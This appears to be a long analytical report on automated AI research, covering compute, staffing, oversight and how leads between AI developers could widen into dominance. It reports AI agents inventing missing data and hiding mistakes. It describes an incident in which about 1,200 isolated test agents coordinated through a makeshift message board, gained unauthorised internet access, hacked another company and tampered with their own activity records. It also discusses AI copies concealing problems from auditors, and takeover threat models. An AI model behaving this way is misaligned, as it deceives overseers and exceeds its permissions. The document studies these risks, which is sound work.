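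AI systems do make such mistakes and sometimes hide them, as when agents in tests invented missing data. Ball says their work becomes less reliable when experiments last several days, though this keeps improving. As models improve, they also get better at checking work. Companies already use language models on a huge scale to filter data and grade answers, and a frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that until recently models could not even rank their own answers.

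Cheating by AI agents could slow the loop or speed it up. An agent that fakes a speed-up wastes time, and someone will probably notice when the next model turns out no better. But if an agent makes a real improvement while ignoring a safety requirement, the loop may go faster. Toner and colleagues expect people to review less of the work as research accelerates and competition pushes companies to move quickly. Some workshop participants also worried that AI systems might use automated research to pursue goals of their own.

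### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that even if AI systems get better at every separate task, the whole may become harder to manage. He accepts that models are now central to their own development, but expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

The loop could slow partly because agents are best at improving a single measure. A lower error on a training test does not always make a model more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, where improving one ability can easily damage another. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. Automatic search for better model designs attracted great excitement when Lambert was a doctoral student, but it never changed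 researchers' jobs.

The loop could also slow because each additional agent contributes less. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot, and some can make use of thirty or forty. But few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble, especially as agents built on similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. Someone also has to decide who gets the chips. Companies may let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on local improvements, but Lambert doubts that they would hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute.

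Lambert connects these problems to the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science understands about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. This is a version of ideas getting harder to find, which Jones's equation already allows for. The friction between agents is a separate, partly organisational problem. Software can copy a successful way of organising work much faster than a company can train managers, so the losses Lambert sees in 2026 may not last.

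A reader who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely replies more directly in a comment on an earlier Interconnects essay. The reader estimates that once AI systems are superhuman programmers, people working without AI would need perhaps five more years to build systems that could do all of AI research. If so, AI help only has to shorten those five years, which it could do even with some friction.

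Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and pointed out that the bottom of every S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. This means that a doubled pace of progress does not refute the argument, but also that the argument is hard to test before progress slows.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and propose controlled experiments instead. To find out whether compute is a bottleneck, a company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, scarce chips would matter less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. A second set of experiments would test algorithms that work in small training runs in increasingly large ones. A third would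 vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much of the progress in software comes from data.

The best tests would be the most expensive, because checking whether an improvement still works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, partly because the equations used to interpret them may also be wrong. Still, any large AI company could afford the randomised-budget tests, which bear directly on the most important number, the elasticity of substitution.

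### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies and 9 academics. They had invited 182. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

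Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched many confident predictions of limits fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group also has reasons to lean the way it does, since believers tend to join the companies, which need to impress investors, and academics earn respect by criticising. The participants were few and chosen partly through personal recommendations, so the study cannot establish how common each view is.

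More evidence may not bring together those who expect slow AI progress and those who expect fast progress. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that both views include explanations for why contrary evidence will turn out to be temporary. For example, when an AI system struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the first group sees the easy tasks running out and the second sees growing momentum. The participants did broadly agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

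METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Their main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

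The two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent, when they assumed that AI systems could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. They still disagreed about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, less than a 0.5 per cent chance, while the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent.

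By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecast concerned a threefold pace, so it remains unresolved. If progress began the last eligible two-year period, 2027 to 2028, at double the old pace and then sped up steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times. The comparison is rough, because METR measured one company's benchmark scores against a more recent baseline, and Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

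Both groups of forecasters correctly doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much, and METR was confident that such growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But the forecasters had treated month-long, open-ended research as the milestone to watch. The pace doubled while AI agents were still failing at such projects, so a large acceleration evidently does not require AI systems that can replace researchers.

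Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that, on a similar extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Both call these extrapolations naive. These projections depend on nothing slowing the loop in the meantime.

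## How automation changes the size and number of research projects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how large a project would build the first machine far smarter than people. He expected that copying a human brain into a computer would take a large, well-funded project because it would require so much equipment and so many kinds of expertise. For AI, he left the answer open. If a self-improving system depended on a few basic principles, a small team or even a lone programmer might supply the last idea, especially if other researchers had published most of the earlier ones. A system with many parts that needed tuning to work together would take a bigger project.

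Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who decide whether and how to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, but the US government controlled it. Automation could shrink both groups while an AI project's chips and budget keep growing.

Some of the field's history supports the older picture of a small team with one insight, which fits the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001. Only eight people wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer. But they published it, and the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, so the companies that could afford the largest training runs gained the most. The scaling and fixing that take up the years between breakthroughs are closer to Bostrom's system with many parts.

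### Staff, chips and money

Anthropic's filings for a planned share sale show in unusual detail what a leading AI project spends on staff and computing. According to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), the company spent 1.7 billion dollars on staff in one quarter, or 107,000 dollars per worker each month, which implies about 5,300 workers. Its compute costs were 5.6 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times that payroll, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). This ratio overstates how far research has shifted from people to chips, because the compute bill includes running Claude for customers.

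Anthropic's own use of Claude is a better sign of the shift. Neely (2026) reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the value of this use at list prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April it overtook the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock. The real cost is lower because Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model. The figure also measures how much the staff use Claude rather than how much they achieve with it. Still, some OpenAI researchers' agents have cost 23,000 dollars a day, and at that rate a month of working days would cost nearly five times as much as the average Anthropic employee.

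The stock of chips has grown much faster than any workforce could. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. It has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

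Most research compute is used to find out what works. The comparison in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of final training runs |
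|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% | 480 million dollars |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 216 million dollars | 12.3% | 27 million dollars |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | 141 million dollars | 22.6% | 32 million dollars |

OpenAI spent the other 90 per cent on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Judging a project's size by its final training run therefore underestimates it about tenfold. A company that follows the leader can skip some of this exploration by learning what worked for the leader. That may be why MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

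The money for all this has to be available years ahead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by early November 2026 Anthropic had signed about 895 billion dollars of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about 45 billion dollars a year, more than six times the current payroll. By dollar value, 70 per cent of the large contracts that Tully examined are non-cancellable, so a company whose sales disappoint can stop hiring but still has to pay for these chips. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies together are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

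So far, automation has not made leading projects small by any of these measures. It may mean that each result needs fewer people, but companies have used the extra capacity to attempt more and are still hiring.

### An AI workforce in the millions

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level without needing more compute to run than today's systems. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they use to approximate a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range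 is 2 million to 200 million.

This calculation assigns all the chips that serve users to research, and a company that did this would lose its customers. If OpenAI gave the AI researchers 1 per cent of that capacity, the central estimate would be 200,000 AI researchers. In Hyperdimensional, Ball similarly expected the effective workforces of frontier companies to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The calculation also counts only labour, but these AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, most of them would add little.

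OpenAI used something like 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve users at the end of 2025, so the estimate of 20 million researchers comes to about twenty per chip. A start-up that spends 300 million dollars on chips for a year can rent between 11,000 and 23,000 of them at the 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. If it uses half of them to run AI researchers, it has the equivalent of more than 100,000 people, far more than any AI laboratory employs. But the other half, which it keeps for experiments, is only about 1 per cent of what OpenAI had for research and training.

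If expert AI labour becomes this cheap, a shortage of researchers will no longer keep small projects small. The start-up would have plenty of ideas and code. Its main disadvantage against OpenAI would be that it could test fewer ideas, and at a smaller scale. It would also need an expert-level model, and the best ones belong to its larger competitors, which set the price and can keep their strongest systems for themselves.

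### What small groups gain

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch in March 2026 that lets one person run a small research operation on a single chip. The person writes instructions in plain English for an AI agent, which edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model has improved, and tries again. The agent can run about a hundred experiments overnight, and the person reads the results in the morning.

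Other projects have been almost as cheap. The research agents that Anthropic and Kirgis et al. tested cost thousands of dollars. A university group can afford this, though it would have to supply the research judgement that such agents still lack.

At 2 dollars an hour for the chip, a five-minute run costs about 17 cents. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost nearly three billion times as much. A small group can compete when cheap experiments predict results at large scale. Otherwise, it has to find a company willing to test its idea, and that company will probably benefit most if the idea works.

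Several new companies work only on self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, aims to automate AI research itself. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders helped create Google's AlphaChip, uses AI to design the chips that AI runs on. Both have raised hundreds of millions of dollars, much less than OpenAI spends on compute in a month. Weco AI has taken a cheaper approach and sells its research agent to others. A start-up like this can do well on problems where a computer scores each attempt, even if it never trains a frontier model.

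### Universities and governments

University researchers could become more productive and still fall further behind the leading AI companies. AI agents can do much of the engineering that used to require a large team, so a professor with a few students can attempt more ambitious projects. These small groups are best suited to work that needs little compute, such as theory, new ideas that show their value at small scale, and independent checks of companies' reported results. They can't test whether a method works in the largest models unless a company gives them access. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than five times the US National Science Foundation's yearly budget of about 9 billion dollars, which has to cover most fields of science.

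Researchers outside the leading AI companies can still rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15 to 20 per cent. But their demand has probably helped raise the hourly price of AI chips by about 30 per cent in 2026, including for small users. If the two companies started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their share of the stock in absolute terms every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, but it shows how fewer projects could afford frontier experiments even as more people do AI research.

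Governments have more choices than universities. They can buy chips for public research, pay for access to companies' models, or build their own models. A rich country could have matched the 5 billion dollars OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Matching 50 billion a year would be a much larger political decision, and the government would need chips that companies have already reserved. For most countries, a realistic aim is to have enough compute and expertise to test other people's models and adapt them to local needs.

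### Fewer people who could object

Replacing researchers with AI also removes people who could object to a dangerous or unlawful plan, refuse to carry it out, or report it to a journalist or regulator. Executives could do this without a bad motive, because AI labour may be cheaper and faster, and a company that keeps people in every step may fall behind one that doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as making AI that builds its own successors ("closing the loop") the core business plan. On this reading, the filing says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI.

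When fewer people know about wrongdoing, it could be less likely that anyone reports it. Suppose that each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 500 such people, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. With 20, the chance is 18 per cent. A small group trying to seize power would also need fewer accomplices in a smaller project.

Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak out. They chose the same employer, often own its shares and may all fear the same punishment, so 500 people can stay silent together. Someone in a group of 20 may also know more and feel more responsible than someone in a group of 500. Whether anyone speaks out depends mainly on how many people with different loyalties can see the important decisions, and a company can reduce that number through secrecy without automating anything.

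Employees have used their leverage both to restrain company leaders and to support them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage after thousands of employees protested. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the company's leadership, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board agreed to Altman's return. Employees succeeded in both cases because the company could not function without them. Automation would weaken that leverage, whichever way they wanted to use it.

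Anthropic's structure gives its staff a formal role in such disputes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust with no financial stake that elects most of the board, a special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and employee shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders need the employees' consent to do this, a smaller workforce would mean that fewer people decide whether to give it.

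People can stop seeing the details of the work long before AI takes their jobs. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems at Anthropic completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. An engineer who approves a summary of what a hundred agents did is less likely to notice a problem than one who wrote the code.

AI systems could take over some of the checking. A company with hundreds of thousands of AI workers could assign many of them to audit the rest and alert the board or an outside regulator. But copies of the same model are even less independent than human colleagues, since whatever leads one copy to overlook or conceal a problem will probably affect the others. The executives being audited might also control the auditors' instructions. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about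 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Agents that cooperate in this way cannot yet replace human witnesses.

The loss of internal critics therefore looks like a serious risk of automation, but not an inevitable result. For now, the companies employ more people than before, and they could move staff from writing code to supervising it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside auditors inside some AI companies, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept such embedded evaluators on its own. Evaluators would help most if they could see the AI systems' work directly and report to someone other than company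 executives.

### Mergers and state-run projects

The number of frontier projects could also fall because companies merge or drop out. xAI became part of SpaceX, and in 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. The deal also includes part of a second data centre, and Epoch AI puts its total price at up to 15 billion dollars a year. xAI thus became a supplier to a competitor, renting out roughly half of its capacity, without the two companies merging. It had not given up its own models, since it also planned a large expansion of the second site.

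Long-term compute contracts could force more such deals. A developer that has promised to pay for chips it cannot use may have to rent them out, find a richer partner or sell itself. Anthropic is in no immediate danger. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because it rented compute at short notice, but it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at mid-year. A smaller company with similar contracts would have less time to recover.

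A government could bring several developers into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had proposed an international version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member countries would run one laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and ban such work elsewhere.

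Pooling resources would speed up research by less than it increased the resources. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's share. If staff and chips both rose 3.5-fold and Jones's λ, which accounts for duplicated effort, were 0.6, research would go about 2.1 times as fast as at OpenAI. A state project could roughly double its research compute if it stopped serving customers, but taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

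The case for a single project rests more on control. With no domestic rival, its leaders could more easily delay a dangerous training run, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But separate companies check one another. Researchers who object to one employer's plans can move to another, and outsiders can compare the companies' results and notice when one of them hides a problem. A single secret project would remove those checks at the same time as automation replaced many of its staff. An international project could let several governments object, if each had real access and a vote. But they would have to agree on when to proceed, and any country outside the project might start its own.

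Automation would make it easier for a government to take over an AI company. A government that seized one today would need thousands of specialists to keep working for it, and many could resign. If AI systems did nearly all the research, the government would mainly need the models, the data centres and a few people who knew how to run them. It might not have to take formal control. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

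## Why faster progress can widen a lead

When AI progress speeds up, a developer can stay the same number of months behind the leader while its systems fall further behind in capability, because each month covers more progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, in a self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

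### Two developers six months apart

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind. The follower's system is as capable as the leader's was six months ago, so the ratio between their capabilities is the factor by which the leader's has grown since then. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's system is always twice as capable as the follower's.

Now suppose that capability grows hyperbolically, for example as 1/(t*−t), where t is the time in months and t* is the time at which capability would become infinite. If t* is 24 for the leader and 30 for the follower, the ratio between them is (30−t)/(24−t), which rises from 1.25 at the start to 7 after 23 months. If capability instead rises by the same amount every month, the ratio shrinks towards 1. In the linear row of the table, the leader starts with twelve months of progress and the follower with six.

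| Type of growth | Ratio at the start | After 12 months | After 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.25 | 1.5 | 7 |

The hyperbolic row is an extreme case. The gap widens much more slowly in Jones's equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes r 1.2. If the leader's first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's efficiency is 1.9 times the follower's at the start, 2.1 times after one year, 2.9 times after three and 6.3 times after five. If λ is 0.4, so that r is 0.8, the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.5 over five years with the same lag.

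A large jump in speed would widen a lead more than this slow compounding. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a developer six months ahead has about 3 times as much as its rival. If automation made progress ten times as fast, the same six-month lead would mean 100,000 times as much. Ord expects growth to speed up, steady and then reach a limit. If it does, the gap between two developers on the same path will widen, then hold steady, and finally close.

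The size of the gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Similarly, a system that fails once in a thousand tasks goes ten times as long between failures as one that fails once in a hundred, but its success rate is only 0.9 percentage points higher. The time lag is the same on either scale, but it does not measure how much the leader can do with its advantage.

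### Whether any lead becomes insurmountable

Some people expect any lead at the moment of full automation to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this view as part of the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents argue that once AI systems do most or all of the research, progress depends only on how good those systems are, so the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. The paper cites an Anthropic pitch deck which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also cites a more cautious claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of months could be decisive if there was a rapid intelligence explosion.

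Full automation widens the relative gap between two developers only if the growth rate keeps rising. Amadori and colleagues describe the expected progress as "exponentially compounding", but if both developers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. The two-developer example also assumes that the follower copies nothing, that both have the same inputs and that progress has no ceiling.

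Copying limits the time lag. If the follower can always obtain whatever the leader had three months earlier, the hyperbolic ratio after 23 months is 4 instead of 7. The gap still widens as progress accelerates, unless copying gets faster too.

A follower with more compute can overtake the leader. With λ = 0.6, twice as many chips make research about 1.5 times as fast at the same level of efficiency. In the example where r is 1.2, a follower that starts six months behind with twice the leader's chips has better algorithms than the leader after about a year. With 1.4 times the chips, roughly OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025, overtaking takes a little over two years. Having 11 per cent more chips would be enough to stop the gap from widening. The follower needs a larger advantage in the extreme hyperbolic case, where its research would have to be 25 per cent faster at any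 given level of capability just to keep the ratio at 1.25.

The leader's better system may also bring in more money for chips. If the leader's share of chips grows, the time lag between it and its rivals gets longer, and the gap in capability can widen even if progress does not accelerate.

The leader also reaches the harder problems first. If both follow the same path, the follower meets those problems six months later, so this does not shorten the lag. But if the problems get harder faster than research ability improves, the leader's growth slows and the capability gap narrows, as when r is 0.8.

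If capability has a ceiling, the gap can become very large and then disappear. Suppose capability in the hyperbolic example cannot go above 1, which is 24 times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches the ceiling after 23 months, when its system is seven times as capable as the follower's. Three months later it is four times as capable, and three months after that the two systems are equal. A ceiling ten times higher would raise the largest ratio to 61, but the follower would still reach the ceiling only six months after the leader.

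Developers' AI systems may not all stop improving at the same level of capability. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could stall because of the type of chip or algorithm, missing training data, or limitations in the AI system that started it. A follower with a better design might overtake a leader held back by its original one. If the follower's design has the lower limit, the leader could stay ahead after both have stopped improving.

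Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, but also considers a "bumpy" scenario in which rapid progress slows after a thousandfold gain. The next large gains would then require better chips and new factories, which take much longer. A developer six months behind in software could catch up while the leader waited for the hardware.

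The leader in AI software could lose its position even if no one copies its algorithms. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to happen first in the United States and to favour the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If faster progress also requires better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands become more important. If it requires robots to build factories, China and the Gulf states may have an advantage because of their industrial base and more permissive regulation.

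A follower that stays six months behind eventually reaches every level the leader has reached, so a growing gap does not necessarily make a lead permanent. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to keep lengthening the lag or use its temporary advantage to stop the follower.

### The length of a takeoff and the lag between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and considered whether one project could finish it before another had properly begun. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one could take minutes. He expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival, as in earlier races for strategic technologies. The Soviet Union,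 for instance, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

If a takeoff lasts a week and the second project is six months behind, the leader finishes long before its rival starts. If it lasts ten years, a six-month lag is only a twentieth of that time, so the two projects' takeoffs overlap almost entirely. Bostrom therefore thought two projects were unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several could plausibly go through a slow one together. A moderate takeoff could go either way.

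A project that finishes first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. But finishing first would not be enough if others could still defend themselves. *The polarity problem draft* states that a single dominant system is likely if the first powerful system tries to prevent others from gaining similar power and the others are not yet established enough to resist.

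The outcome also depends on when the takeoff begins. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of an AI system's improvement comes from the system itself. Katja Grace observes in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that before crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. This fits what happened in 2026, when Anthropic's progress appeared to have doubled in speed although people still directed the research. Rivals could go through much of the same acceleration before any company fully automated its research.

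The leader may also need to outpace more than its nearest rival. One estimate in the reading group's discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is fifty times as large as that team's budget, so by the same arithmetic OpenAI would need to become about 200 times more productive. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

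### One project against the world

In their 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself too quickly for the rest of the world to keep up. Yudkowsky thought it could. He argued that a fairly small change in brain design had given humans an enormous advantage over other apes, and that an AI able to redesign its own thinking might gain a similar advantage over everyone else. He also expected AI designs to differ so much that rivals could not easily exchange improvements.

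Hanson thought progress came mostly from many small innovations, which firms developed separately and shared through trade and imitation. A project that tried to do everything itself would lose access to most of them. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team made important inventions, including the mouse, but never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because better tools for handling text left the team's brains unchanged.

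The history of language models partly supports each of them. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. That looks more like a few big insights than Hanson's many small ones. But researchers published both, and competing companies adopted them, as Hanson would have expected. If a company made an equally large discovery today and kept it secret, its rivals would have to find it themselves or wait for it to leak.

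### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

One AI project might become dominant even if progress is gradual and spread across many projects. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain such a lead at 30 per cent or more.

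A project could widen its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret innovations a year, its nearest rival makes 10, and everyone else publishes 100. The leader's advantage over that rival grows by two innovations a year, because both can use the 100 public ones.

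With these numbers, however, the leader's advantage after three years is less than 2 per cent, since it can use 336 innovations and its rival 330. If everyone else published only 10 innovations a year, the totals would be 66 and 60, a difference of 10 per cent. Secrecy therefore matters most when little of the progress is public. Kokotajlo adds that the gap would grow much faster if each innovation also sped up later research.

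Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. In Kokotajlo's scenario, leaks, spying and sales cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which could still be enough. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months would bring as much progress as 5 to 50 years did then. A six-month lead would match a 30-year lead from that period only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

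The followers could also pool their secrets. In the example above, five rivals that each made 10 innovations a year would have 50 together, compared with the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. But this would matter less once AI systems did most of the research and could exchange results as files. Kokotajlo also argued that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could gain a decisive lead.

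The argument was weakest on money. Kokotajlo had assumed that investors could support a secretive project for several years. Christiano objected that a project that refused to sell its technology would give up revenue that its competitors could reinvest. In an economy growing that fast, investors who were rich one year might be comparatively poor two or three years later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed". He came to think widely distributed progress works strongly against a decisive lead, but he still considered such a lead possible.

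A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. A company could sell the use of its AI systems without revealing how it built them, as the leading developers already do. The sales bring in money for more chips, but they also let competitors learn from the systems' outputs.

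## How followers catch up, and how large the gaps are

Besides buying access to a leader's models, rivals read its papers, hire its staff, repeat results that they know to be possible, and study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some may steal what they cannot get otherwise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this diffusion narrows a gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, since a trick that both can use leaves their relative positions unchanged. It considers companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, which include many Chinese and open-weight developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

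### How advances spread

The simplest way for followers to catch up is to read what leaders publish. Once Google had described the Transformer, any company could build one. Leaders also learn from followers' papers, such as the one in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes several Chinese advances in model design and training as industry standards.

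Repeating a known result costs less than discovering it, because the follower can skip many of the failed attempts. Just knowing that something works also helps a company decide to pay for it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But a follower still has to work out the missing details and train its own model, which may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs.

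People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. This does not clearly favour followers, because richer companies can pay more. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the decline in the past year. This could leave more expertise with developers elsewhere.

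An open-weight release gives other developers a finished model that they can run, modify and study. It usually does not include the training data or a record of what went wrong during development. A start-up can begin with such a model and use its own compute to improve it. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. This way of catching up depends on companies continuing to release their models, and both Alibaba and Meta have wavered on doing so.

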